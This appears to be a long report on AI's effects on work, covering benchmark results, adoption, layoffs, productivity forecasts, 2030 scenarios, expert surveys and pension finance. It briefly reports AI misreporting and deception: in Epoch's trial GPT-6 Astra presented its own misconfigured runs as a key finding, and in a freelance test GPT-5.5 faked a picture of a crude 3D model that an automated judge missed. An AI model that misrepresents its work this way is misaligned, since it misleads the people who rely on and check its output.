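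The company Cognition launched FrontierCode 2.0, a programming test, in October 2026. It grades a change to a program by whether the program's maintainers would accept it, a higher standard than whether the code runs. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1 per cent, the best result in the comparison Anthropic published in November. Good results are also getting cheaper. OpenAI's smaller model, GPT-6.2 Sol, came within half a point of its larger one, GPT-6.2 Astra, at about a fifth of the cost, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026).

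METR records how long skilled people need for a range of tasks, mostly in software, and finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. It calls this length the model's time horizon. A model that completes 80 per cent of one-hour tasks, 50 per cent of four-hour tasks and 20 per cent of sixteen-hour tasks has a time horizon of four hours. In March 2025 METR put the best model's horizon at about an hour and found that the figure had doubled roughly every seven months. Leading models now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

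Time horizons are a good measure of AI's ability in programming but not in work in general. On the Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety found that models were no less likely to succeed at projects that had taken a professional longer. Models can finish some digital art or code in minutes that would take a person hours, but they fail to transcribe music, which a skilled professional does quickly. A time horizon of one day in software therefore does not mean that AI can do a day's work in other occupations.

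### Epoch AI's trial of its own work

Epoch AI has tested models on its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. For each task, it lists the requirements an employee's work would have to meet, and scores a model by the share of those requirements its work meets. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that in October 2026 the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65 per cent on average.

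Epoch repeated the trial in November with six models, including the newest ones from Anthropic and OpenAI. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 per cent, but that no model met the standard for employees on any task. Two Claude models reached the level Epoch expects of a contractor on one task, analysing a data centre. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra score about the same on Epoch's index of standard benchmarks, so the index would not have predicted the 17-point gap between them.

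The models did best at clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis, and worst at work that required judgement. In October, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models but set too low a limit on the length of their reasoning and answers, so 22 per cent of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Fable 5.1 produced a chart too cluttered to read easily, despite having many examples of Epoch's house style to copy. In November, models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and preferred their own work to better work by people.

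These results slightly understate what AI can do at Epoch, because Epoch removed a basic chart-making task from the trial once Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try. Staff now partly automate that step in their daily work. If Epoch keeps removing tasks that AI can do, models could go on failing every remaining task while people do less and less of the work.

Epoch is also a single small employer whose staff do research at computers. It has high standards and chose tasks that matter to its own work. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*, a precursor to the trial, used three tasks its author expected to be difficult for AI, and the models of February 2026 failed all three. A trial at an insurance office or a travel agency might produce quite different scores.

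### Why a high score need not replace a worker

Much work is useful only if nearly all of it is right. Suppose a report has to meet 20 requirements, and a model has the same independent chance of meeting each one.

| Chance of meeting each requirement | Reports that meet all 20 |
|---|---|
| 65% | 0.02% |
| 82% | 2% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

Real mistakes tend to cluster, so more reports would be entirely correct than the table suggests. But the pattern also appears in practice. Claude Fable 5 leads on AA-Briefcase, a 91-task test of knowledge work, but fully solves only 3 per cent of the tasks, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*.

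The table also implies that the amount of finished work AI produces could rise suddenly. A rise from 65 to 82 per cent hardly changes the number of reports that need no correction, while a rise from 95 to 99 per cent more than doubles it. An employer who judged AI only by finished reports would see almost no progress for years and then a great deal quickly.

A model that never finishes a task can still replace workers. Suppose a person takes ten hours to write a report, but only five to check and correct an AI draft. Two people can then do the work of four. If customers want no more reports than before, half the staff are no longer needed, but if lower prices double the demand, everybody keeps their job.

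The time saved depends on how easy the mistakes are to find. If checking the draft took eight hours instead of two, the report would take eleven hours, and the person would finish sooner by writing it alone. Better models can make checking harder. The Decoder reports that weaker models miss files or produce unusable results, while stronger ones meet the obvious requirements but miss details that a person would notice only by comparing several sources.

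Another AI system could do the checking, but so far AI checkers accept too much bad work. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge for freelance projects and tuned it until it passed about as much of the older models' work as human reviewers did. It then passed 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's projects, while human reviewers passed 6.3 per cent. In one project, GPT-5.5 made a crude, misshapen 3D model of a bathroom and used an image generator to fake the picture of it. To notice this, a judge has to open the 3D file in the right program and look at it. Today's agents are worst at operating such programs, so the automated judge tends to miss the worker's mistakes.

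Some employers may accept work that is merely good enough. Bove (2026), in *MIT created duplicate AI workers to tackle thousands of different tasks*, reports that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tried AI on thousands of tasks and found its work "minimally sufficient" most of the time. Such work would do for an internal memo but not for a court filing. Epoch's contractor and employee standards differ in a similar way, and many people earn their living from work that meets the lower standard.

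Upwork's own test used 322 jobs that clients had posted and freelancers had completed. Expert freelancers listed 5 to 20 criteria for each job, which counted as complete only if the agent met all the critical ones. People Managing People's *What Your Agents Can’t Finish Without You* argues that the number of jobs agents finished matters less than how much human effort it took to help them finish. That effort is still labour, even if an employer records the job as automated.

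Most jobs also include tasks that no test of computer work covers. In the essay *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026), Ethan Mollick, who writes about AI at work, defines AGI as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer, which is far narrower than the definition in economic models. He judges that Fable 5.2 almost meets his definition, but adds that using a computer is only one task among many in most actual jobs. For example, AI may soon write up a nurse's notes very well, but somebody still has to change the dressings.

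### How much work firms hand over

Generative AI reached about 53 per cent of the population within three years of its mass-market launch, faster than the personal computer or the internet, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The report also estimates that American consumers get $172 billion a year in value from it beyond what they pay, equal to roughly half a per cent of US GDP. But neither figure measures how much work people have given AI. The adoption figure counts everyone who has tried it, so a person who asks a chatbot to improve an email counts as much as a firm that has automated its accounts department.

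The highest figures for work handed over to AI come from the companies that make it. Anthropic says Claude wrote more than 90 per cent of the company's new code in September 2026. *AI copyright shifts to live answers as Brazil halts Meta* (Linford, 2026) also reports this figure. It is compatible with a score of 49 per cent on FrontierCode, because a company's engineers can tell the model what to change and try again until the code is good. The 90 per cent measures the share of new code Claude wrote, however many attempts it took.

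Writing code is also only part of a programmer's job. If engineers used to spend 30 per cent of their time writing code, and AI now writes 90 per cent of it, AI has taken over 27 per cent of their old work. They may spend some of that saved time reviewing the AI's code. Anthropic estimates that Claude led only 26 per cent of the company's research and development in August.

Few employers resemble Anthropic. Its staff know the models especially well, it can run them without paying another company's mark-up, and software can test much of the models' output. It is also short of engineers' time and has much to gain from being first to market. A hospital has none of these advantages and must also protect patients' records. Anthropic's figure shows how much of one kind of work a very willing employer can hand over, but it is weak evidence of how much an average employer has handed over.

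Cost determines whether many employers use AI for a task. On AA-Briefcase, the cost per task ranged from about 4 cents for DeepSeek V4 Flash to more than $31 for Fable 5. A law firm might pay $31 to save an hour of a partner's time, but a shop would not pay that to save a clerk ten minutes. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, report that Fable 5.2 is already too expensive for many tasks, and they expect AI's effects to become even more uneven. Their benchmark deliberately excludes industries such as government and real estate and focuses on fields where the best models are worth most, such as chip design, finance and law.

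Price may not remain an obstacle for long. Agents' Last Exam, which uses 1,490 real assignments from more than 250 professionals, is meant to test predictions that AI agents would surpass people in almost all jobs by 2027. PYMNTS reported the first results under the title *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks*. In November, OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.5 points higher than Fable 5.2 on this exam at 5 per cent of the cost.

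A cheap and capable model can still be hard to use for paid work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, finds that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted. Firms get the most from such a model when they can describe a task exactly, but many have never had to write down what their staff do.

### Jobs, layoffs and young workers

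The US unemployment rate was 4.0 per cent in November 2026, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs*. That is low by historical standards and below the 4.6 per cent peak the CBO had projected for the year. But hiring had stalled, and the number of jobs fell slightly.

Unemployment can stay low while employers add no jobs, partly because the labour force now hardly grows. When it grew by more than 1 per cent a year, the economy had to add well over 100,000 jobs a month to keep unemployment steady. A flat job count, which would have signalled weak demand for workers a few years ago, could now equally reflect a shortage of new ones. The unemployment rate alone is not enough to tell how much AI contributes.

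Some employers say they are cutting jobs because of AI. The investment bank Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 such layoffs between May 2023 and October 2026, as Fortune reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*. That is about 5,000 a month, in a country where employers lay off or dismiss around 1.7 million people in an ordinary month. The pace has risen. The recruitment firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted more than 100,000 job cuts attributed to AI in the first half of 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live*. This is about 17,000 a month, still only 1 per cent of all layoffs.

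Such counts can be too high or too low. A chief executive who hired too many people may blame AI for layoffs because that sounds more forward-looking than admitting a mistake. But the counts miss jobs cut because of AI when the firm doesn't give that reason, and posts left empty when somebody retires. They also leave out jobs that AI creates. Goldman estimates that construction employment linked to data centres is 319,000 above its trend, more than all the layoffs it attributes to AI, though workers who lose jobs such as copywriting are unlikely to move into trades such as electrical work.

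If firms respond to AI by hiring less, the effect should appear first among young people. For *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University looked for this effect in the records of ADP, the largest American payroll company. They found that since late 2022, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, had fallen by 13 per cent relative to less exposed occupations. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew, and pay hardly changed.

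Other economists doubt that AI was the cause. Interest rates rose steeply in 2022, just before ChatGPT appeared, and technology companies that had hired too many people during the pandemic stopped recruiting. The Stanford economists reply that they compared workers within the same company, which removes the effect of any shock that hits all its staff equally. This is a good but incomplete answer, because a company in trouble usually stops hiring beginners before it dismisses anyone, and it may cut back more on programmers than on receptionists for reasons unrelated to AI.

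In Denmark, by contrast, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found that using chatbots did not change workers' average earnings. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025) linked a survey of workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records of their pay and hours, and ruled out average effects larger than about 1 per cent. Both findings could be right, because the effect could be large for beginners but small on average. Both studies used data from before the agents of 2026, which can do far more on their own than the chatbots of 2024.

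The labour share has fallen, as the task model predicts when machines take over people's work. In the American business sector outside farming, the Bureau of Labor Statistics put it at 53.8 per cent in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest since its records began in 1947. But most of the fall from above 60 per cent around 2000 happened before 2015, when no firm used generative AI. AI may be adding to the decline now, but this series cannot show whether it is, because large profits at a few technology companies would lower the share even if those companies had replaced no workers.

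### Why calm figures are weak evidence about full automation

AI has not made a large part of the American workforce unnecessary. If it had, unemployment would be higher than its current 4 per cent, or participation would have fallen sharply. But AI can now do more than assist professionals. It has completed whole freelance projects that reviewers judged as good as a professional's.

Until automation has gone a long way, employment data cannot show whether machines will eventually do everything or people will always keep some tasks. In Korinek and Suh's scenario with AGI in five years, wages collapse only after about three years. During the first two, pay is steady and labour's share of income falls, much as in the United States in 2026. The same could happen in their business-as-usual scenario, in which people keep some tasks indefinitely.

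Test scores change sooner, but they can also mislead. The best automation rate on the Remote Labor Index rose more than sixfold in less than a year. If it did so again, it would pass 90 per cent, but the remaining projects may be harder than those already done, and each new jump may need a bigger budget. Even a score of 100 per cent would cover only projects that come from 23 of Upwork's 64 categories and involve no physical work or conversation with clients.

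A better early sign would be employers no longer checking the work they give to AI, much as people don't check a calculator. A firm that stops checking has judged that the remaining errors cost less than paying someone to catch them. Epoch, which studies AI, has nearly reached that point with simple charts. If employers outside AI research stopped checking whole reports, that would be stronger evidence that people are becoming unnecessary than a high test score or a bad month for jobs.

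## How forecasters estimate AI's effect on work

Economists cannot yet tell from employment data how far automation will go, so those who want figures for 2030 or 2050 have to assume what AI will be able to do and how quickly firms will use it. Their estimates of the productivity gain over ten years range from under 1 per cent to about 20 per cent, even when they use the same formula.

### Counting the tasks AI can do

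The formula comes from Hulten's theorem. When one small part of an economy becomes cheaper, total factor productivity rises by the saving multiplied by that part's share of all costs. If postage makes up 1 per cent of costs and its price falls by 30 per cent, productivity rises by 0.3 per cent. For AI, this gives

productivity gain ≈ tasks AI can do × share of them that firms hand to AI × labour's share of costs × saving per task

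Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, reached one of the lowest estimates. Based on other studies, he assumed that AI could affect about 20 per cent of American tasks, that firms could profitably automate 23 per cent of those within ten years, and that labour costs for each automated task would fall by 27 per cent. An early version put the productivity gain at 0.71 per cent over the decade, according to Cunningham (2025) in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*. The paper's abstract now gives a gain of no more than 0.66 per cent.

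Other economists put different numbers into the formula. Martin Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Anton Korinek assumed in 2023 that AI would make all cognitive workers 30 per cent more productive. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) measured how much more AI helps consultants, data analysts and managers as the models improve, then extended that trend by ten years.

| Estimate | Tasks AI can do | Share handed to AI | Labour's share of costs | Gain per task | Total gain |
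|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, ten years | 20% | 23% | 57% | 27% | 0.7% |
| Korinek and colleagues, middle scenario for 2030 | 30% | 40% | 60% | 45% (in logs) | 3.2% |
| Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, ten years | 60% | 100% | Already included | 30% | 18% |
| *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, ten years | 20% | 100% | 57% | 175% | 20% |

The last row is too high because it leaves out adoption and uses a rise in productivity instead of a saving, which can never exceed 100 per cent. A worker who becomes 175 per cent more productive finishes a task in 36 per cent of the time, a saving of 64 per cent. With that figure and Acemoglu's 23 per cent for adoption, the total gain is 1.7 per cent, a little over twice his own estimate.

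Acemoglu's inputs are also open to question. The 23 per cent comes from a study of computer vision, which often requires a firm to pay for a purpose-built system, whereas an office can use a general language model almost at once. The 27 per cent comes from early trials with call-centre staff and writers. According to *AI Economics* (2026), different estimates of the gain per task explain the whole gap between Acemoglu's result and a larger one from Anthropic. Conversations with Claude suggest that it cuts the time for a task by about 80 per cent, but Korinek and colleagues use only 26 to 36 per cent, in line with trials inside firms.

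*Contra Acemoglu on AI* objects that Acemoglu claims to cover all of AI's economic effects but leaves out the most important ones. His formula does omit new products and faster science, which matter more the further ahead one looks. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) still uses his method to forecast a productivity gain of 1.5 per cent by 2035 and 3.7 per cent by 2075. Its list of tasks that AI can do comes from a study of 2023 language models, so the 2075 figure is weak evidence of what AI will do by then.

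A productivity gain is also a poor measure of how much labour an economy needs. The formula gives the same answer whether AI helps a worker to save an hour or does that hour's work alone. Goldman Sachs tried to separate the two in 2023. Its economists counted a job as replaced if AI could do at least half of its tasks, and as assisted if AI could do between 10 and 49 per cent. By this rule, AI would replace 7 per cent of American jobs, assist 63 per cent and leave 30 per cent unaffected. The cut-off is arbitrary. If AI does 49 per cent of the work in an office of 100 people, the rule counts all 100 jobs as assisted, even though about half of the workers may no longer be needed.

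### Anthropic's scenarios for 2030

At the Anthropic Institute, Korinek and colleagues built a framework that adds the missing steps from productivity to wages and unemployment. It divides workers into those in cognitive occupations, who make up 62 per cent of American workers, and everyone else. In the framework, AI affects only the first group's work. The user chooses how many tasks AI can affect, how often firms use it, how much it saves, how often it replaces the worker, and how many new tasks appear for people.

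| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How often firms use AI for them | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Cut in cost per task | 26% | 36% | 55% |
| Share of AI use that replaces the worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per automated task | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| **Results at the start of 2030** | | | |
| GDP growth per year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
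| Cognitive workers' wage, compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other workers' wage, compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Labour share | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment rate | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

In the extreme scenario, AI does 30 per cent of all tasks (50 per cent × 60 per cent), and in nine cases out of ten it does them without a worker. Cognitive employment falls 21.5 per cent below its mid-2026 level. Some of the people who lose their jobs find others, but an accountant cannot become an electrician at once. In the model, therefore, a job search outside a person's own group of occupations is 17 per cent as effective as one within it in normal times, and 4 per cent as effective in the extreme scenario.

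Total pay in the extreme scenario is almost exactly what it would have been without AI, because labour receives a smaller share of a larger output. The gain goes to owners of capital, whose income is 81 per cent higher. The average wage is 9.7 per cent higher than without AI, but this result depends on how strongly the supply of capital responds, which nobody has measured for AI. If it responded only a third as strongly as Korinek and colleagues assume, the average wage would be 9.2 per cent lower than without AI.

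These scenarios carry no probabilities. They resemble the variants that Britain's statistics office publishes with its population projections, but they differ from one another much more. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned in 2025 that AI could push unemployment to 10 to 20 per cent within five years. Only the extreme scenario comes close to that. In August 2026, a survey of 10,980 American adults found expectations closer to the middle scenario. When Korinek and colleagues put the survey answers into the model, the median result was GDP 8.6 per cent higher by 2030 than without AI.

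All three scenarios start from the same estimate, that AI does 1.4 per cent of the economy's tasks in mid-2026, and they diverge almost entirely after 2027. The framework cannot show whether labour could become unnecessary, because it leaves out robots and limits AI to cognitive work. It also assumes the labour force grows at the same rate with or without AI. Displaced workers keep looking until they find a job, much as in official forecasts.

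### Dating automation from computing power

The framework takes AI's abilities in 2030 as given. The simplest way to predict them is to extend the trend in test scores. The 2025 blog post *GDPval models could automate the U.S. economy by 2027* did this with OpenAI's test of professional tasks, and got different dates depending on whether it plotted win rates, their logarithms or the odds of winning. None of these projections includes the time firms need to adopt a model.

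Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) starts from computing power instead. Its measure, effective compute, counts better algorithms as if they were extra chips. Leaving aside tasks that machines can already do, its central equation is

share of tasks automated = (log *C* − log *S*) ÷ (log *T* − log *S*)

where *C* is the effective compute behind the largest model, *S* is the amount at which automation begins, and *T* is the amount at which AI can do everything. Suppose *S* is 10^28 operations and *T* is 10^36. These numbers are only an illustration. A model trained with 10^32 operations is halfway between them on this scale, so it can do half the tasks, and each further tenfold increase adds another eighth.

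The remaining compute runs "digital workers". The number of digital workers on a task equals the compute assigned to it divided by the compute needed to match one person. Human and digital workers combine with capital and natural resources to produce output. Some of that output pays for more chips and research, and the cycle repeats.

In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025) report that with GATE's default settings, growth passes 20 per cent a year when AI can do only about 30 per cent of tasks. Growth can be this fast even though the remaining tasks should act as weak links (the model's elasticity of substitution between tasks is only about 0.6), because displaced workers move to those tasks. If machines did 30 per cent of tasks in unlimited amounts and everybody moved to the other 70 per cent, the economy's effective supply of labour would rise 2.5-fold. That is 25 per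 cent a year if the change takes four years, but 2.3 per cent a year if it takes forty. The rapid growth in GATE therefore depends at least as much on how quickly AI takes over tasks as on how many it can do.

GATE forecasts rapid growth because it assumes a single planner who invests whatever is best for society, which in 2025 would have been $25 trillion. OpenAI's Stargate project, one of the largest actual investment plans, was for $500 billion. Potlogea and Ho themselves call the default forecast of 23 per cent growth in 2027 extremely unlikely. They also ran the model with doubtful investors, developers who capture only part of the benefit of their research, and workers who cannot change tasks. Growth was still 12 per cent a year once AI could do 40 per cent of tasks.

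GATE assumes that full automation will happen, so its results are not evidence for that assumption. Users can make the model's investors uncertain, but this changes only what the investors believe, and AI still ends up doing every task. According to Epoch AI's announcement of *GATE* (2025), the model lets AI replace physical workers without robots. On the other hand, it may understate growth because it leaves out any effect of AI on research outside computing. Epoch recommends using the results to understand how the model's parts interact, not as precise predictions.

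### What economists and AI researchers expect

Surveys let experts weigh considerations a model leaves out. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 people who work in the AI industry or on AI policy, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took each person about eight hours. It described three levels of AI ability in 2030, and respondents estimated how likely each was and what would follow.

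| AI in 2030 | Example from software | Economists' average probability | Median forecast of US participation rate in 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | Does half of freelance jobs that take a person a day | 39% | 59.2% |
| Moderate progress | Does almost all freelance jobs that take five days | 47% | 57.0% |
| Rapid progress | Surpasses all freelance software engineers | 14% | 55.0% |

Labour force participation was 62.6 per cent at the start of 2025. The median economist, when not told which scenario to assume, expected it to fall to 61.0 per cent by 2030 and 58.3 per cent by 2050. Karger and colleagues estimate that rapid progress would eliminate about 10 million jobs. They multiply the gap of 4.2 percentage points between the slow and rapid scenarios by the 270 million Americans aged 16 and over, which gives 11 million, and round down. Their estimate is close to the difference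 of 9.7 million workers between low and high immigration in Ruggles's projection.

AI is only part of the reason for these low forecasts. The CBO projects participation of 62.1 per cent for the late 2040s. Even assuming slow AI progress, the economists forecast a rate about 3 points lower, so some of the gap must come from different views about ageing, retirement or other trends.

In the rapid-progress scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, and is as cheap and reliable as they are. The median economist still expects more than half of adults to be working or looking for work twenty years later, and GDP to grow by only 3.5 per cent a year. In Anthropic's extreme scenario, GDP grows by 15 per cent, though AI does less than a third of tasks. The economists' most common explanation was slow adoption, since electricity and personal computers took decades to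 measurably raise productivity. They also mentioned shortages of energy and chips, trade wars and ageing.

They were much less sure of this forecast than the median suggests. If AI progresses rapidly, their range for labour force participation in 2050 is 45.5 to 61.0 per cent, according to HCAMag's *A.I. could push 10 million Americans out of the work force*. Karger and colleagues found that most of the disagreement is about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, so faster technical progress alone would not bring the experts into agreement. Cunningham had argued instead that economists disagree mainly about how capable AI will become.

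The sample is small and may be unrepresentative. Of 4,866 experts invited, 147 completed the survey, and only two of the economists came from the group of Nobel laureates and other well-known names. The answers also predate most of the AI systems of 2026. Leading models are already close to the slow scenario's 2030 standard for software, so respondents might now give that scenario a lower probability.

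AI researchers have given earlier dates, but their answers depend on how the question is worded. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 of them when machines would have an even chance of outperforming people at every task. The combined answer was 2047, but it was 2116 when the question was about automating every occupation. An occupation consists of tasks, so the two dates should be close together. A year earlier, the answers had been 2060 and 2164. One year of AI progress made the forecasts 13 and 48 years earlier, whereas the United Nations changed its projection of world population in 2100 by about 6 per cent in a decade.

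### Why demographic errors grow more slowly

Suppose demographers expect 20 per cent too many births every year from 2026. In 2040 their forecast of people aged 20 to 64 is still exactly right, because the children who were forecast but never born would be at most 14. The forecast is 2 per cent too high in 2050 and 11 per cent too high in 2070. Only migration can make it wrong sooner. Demographers can see the mistake in birth registers within a year or two, long before employers notice it.

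Forecasts of automation can't start from a known population, as demographic forecasts do. The nearest equivalent is the stock of chips and data centres. Analysts can predict that stock a year or two ahead, but better algorithms keep changing how much work each chip can do. Adoption is also uncertain. By 2030, less than four years into the forecast, cognitive employment differs by 21 percentage points between Anthropic's modest and extreme scenarios.

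The formula for productivity gains multiplies four uncertain numbers, so if each is twice as high as it should be, the result is 16 times too high. A labour-force projection also multiplies numbers, but forecasters can usually predict the working-age population and its participation rate to within a few per cent over a decade.

Demographers can also measure how wrong their forecasts tend to be. The United Nations bases its probabilities on how birth and death rates have varied across many countries since 1950. No country has ever automated all its work, so the probabilities in AI surveys can only be personal judgements. The demographic record is useful, but it doesn't guarantee accurate forecasts. Official projections for South Korea repeatedly assumed that fertility would recover, but it fell to 0.72 children per woman in 2023, which will reduce the number of young Koreans entering the workforce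 in the 2040s.

Predictions of mass unemployment have a worse record. In 1964 a group of American academics and activists warned President Johnson that computers and automation were breaking the link between jobs and incomes. Unemployment fell from 5.2 per cent that year to 3.5 per cent in 1969. Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, predicted in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. In 2013 Carl Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University classed 47 per cent of American jobs as at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. Many readers mistook this estimate of what technology might make possible for a forecast of unemployment, which is still low.

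These predictions failed for different reasons. Simon overestimated the machines of 1985, so his mistake is weak evidence about systems that can do far more. The 1964 warning was wrong mainly about the economy, where new jobs appeared as machines took over old ones. The economists in the 2026 survey disagree mostly about whether that would happen again.

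## Pensions if income no longer comes mainly from work

State pensions depend heavily on forecasts of work. In most rich countries, today's workers pay for today's pensions out of their wages, an arrangement called pay-as-you-go. A government that promises a pension for 2060 has to guess how many people will be working then and what they will earn. Pizzinelli and Tavares (2025), in *AI and the Future of Work in an Aging Economy*, note that ageing puts a particular strain on such schemes. The American old-age dependency ratio rose from 19 per cent in 1990 to 25 per cent in 2020, and they expect it to reach 36 per cent by 2050.

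### Contributions in an ageing country

A pay-as-you-go scheme balances when workers pay in as much as pensioners take out, which means that

contribution rate = (average pension ÷ average wage) × (pensioners ÷ workers)

Suppose the average wage is $50,000 and the average pension is half of that. If there are 30 pensioners for every 100 workers, pensions cost $750,000 and wages add up to $5 million, so workers have to contribute 15 per cent of their wages. With 52 pensioners for every 100 workers, they have to contribute 26 per cent. The OECD average is projected to be 52 per 100 in 2060, and some member countries will pass 70.

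Actual contribution rates would have to be higher, because the dependency ratio counts everyone of working age and not all of them work. If 75 out of 100 have a job, the rates in the example become 20 and 35 per cent.

A government could keep the contribution rate at 15 per cent by cutting the average pension from 50 to 29 per cent of the average wage, or by raising the pension age until there are only 30 pensioners per 100 workers again. Productivity growth lowers the required rate only if pensions rise more slowly than wages. If productivity grows by 1.2 per cent a year, as the European Commission assumes for the long run, wages would be about 50 per cent higher by 2060. If pensions rose only with prices, they would fall to a third of the average wage, and a contribution rate of 17 per cent would be enough.

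### When output doubles and contributions fall

The formula does not include GDP. This makes little difference in a conventional economy, where wages are a fairly steady share of output, but it would matter a great deal if that share fell towards zero, as Restrepo expects once machines can do every job.

The table follows a country with 100 workers whose GDP starts at 100. Pensions keep the same purchasing power throughout.

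| | Today | Ageing only | Ageing and automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Labour share | 60% | 60% | 20% |
| Total wages | 60 | 60 | 40 |
| Pensioners per 100 workers | 30 | 52 | 52 |
| Cost of pensions | 9 | 15.6 | 15.6 |
| Cost as a share of GDP | 9% | 15.6% | 7.8% |
| Revenue from a 15% contribution | 9 | 9 | 6 |
| Contribution rate needed | 15% | 26% | 39% |

In the last column, the country is twice as rich, and pensions take a smaller share of its output than they did before it aged. But total wages have fallen by a third, so the same contribution rate raises 6 instead of 9. The pension scheme is therefore still insolvent, even though the country can easily afford its pensions. To cover the cost, workers would have to contribute 39 per cent of their reduced pay.

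A scheme that ties pensions to wages would fail in a different way. Pensions would fall by a third along with pay, so a contribution of 26 per cent would cover them, but pensioners would be poorer in a country whose output had doubled. Social Security, the American state pension, uses average wages to set the benefits of people who newly qualify, as the Concord Coalition explains, but then raises those benefits in line with prices.

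Pension contributions shrink only if the labour share falls by a larger factor than output rises. If output doubles, a labour share of 60 per cent has to drop below 30 per cent before contributions shrink. Even in Anthropic's extreme scenario for 2030, total pay hardly changes, so a pension scheme would collect about as much money as before, but its income wouldn't grow with the economy.

### What American projections assume

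The CBO projects that payroll taxes, which pay for Social Security and part of the Medicare health insurance for older people, will raise 5.7 per cent of GDP in 2026 and 5.7 per cent in 2036. Its extended baseline keeps them near that level until 2056. If tax rates do not change, this implies that the earnings people pay the tax on will stay at roughly the same share of GDP for thirty years. For the first ten years the CBO says so directly: wages and salaries are 42.0 per cent of GDP in 2026 and average 42.1 per cent from 2031 to 2036. (This is lower than the labour share because it leaves out benefits and the income of the self-employed.)

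Payroll tax revenue does not exactly track the labour share. Americans pay Social Security tax only on earnings up to an annual limit, and the Concord Coalition reports that the CBO expected the share of earnings below that limit to keep falling until the mid-2050s. This would reduce revenue even if the labour share stayed constant, so a flat projection leaves little room for the labour share to fall as well. The CBO's long-term model includes labour's share of income as a variable, but most of the model's variables are relatively stable in the long run, according to a 2019 CBO presentation.

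A stable labour share is a defensible baseline assumption, though labour's share of American business income has fallen since 2000. If it fell by a quarter from its current level, payroll taxes would drop from 5.7 to about 4.3 per cent of GDP.

The system is short of money even without such a fall. Social Security's retirement fund will run out of reserves in 2032, according to AEI. Spending on Social Security and Medicare exceeds payroll taxes and premiums by 2.7 per cent of GDP in 2026, and the gap averages 5.2 per cent from 2047 to 2056. The CBO's allowance for AI does little to close the gap. An extra 1 per cent of output in 2036 would bring in about $27 billion in payroll taxes, in a year when Social Security costs $2.7 trillion.

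Larger gains from AI might not fix the budget either. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, analysed scenarios that combine faster growth with lost jobs, more inequality and a larger share of income going to capital. Elmendorf, a former director of the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), told Columbia Gorge News that faster growth can improve the budget if the government does nothing for the people AI displaces, but he neither expects nor recommends such inaction. He would assume a bigger boost from AI than the CBO does, but thinks nobody can know the right number.

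### What the dependency ratio would stop measuring

The OECD takes its figure of 52 per cent to mean that each person of working age will have to support themselves and provide half of an older person's income. This is a fair description as long as people of working age produce nearly everything. The OECD thinks they will, since it denies that AI can substitute for missing workers.

The number of pensioners per worker would be a poor guide to pension costs in an automated economy where compute does nine times as much work as people. Losing half the workers would double that number but reduce output by only 5 per cent, so pensions that used to cost 7.8 per cent of GDP would cost 8.2 per cent. In a conventional economy, they would eventually cost 15.6 per cent.

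In such an economy, most people of working age would also depend on income from machines, so dividing the population by age would show little about who supports whom. A more useful measure would compare the cost of supporting everyone who lacks an adequate income with the income the government can tax.

The answer would depend largely on who owns the capital. In the last column of the table, owners of capital receive 160, before replacing worn-out machines. If pension funds own a tenth of the capital, their 16 covers the entire 15.6 cost of pensions. If a few families own all of it, the government has to raise the 15.6 from them or from their customers. Two countries with the same GDP and dependency ratio could therefore differ in whether they need taxes to pay for pensions.

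### Taxing consumption, rents and AI

Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, ask how governments could raise money as the labour share falls. They first work out the most that taxes on labour could ever bring in:

maximum revenue ÷ GDP = *s* ÷ (1 + *ε* × *s*)

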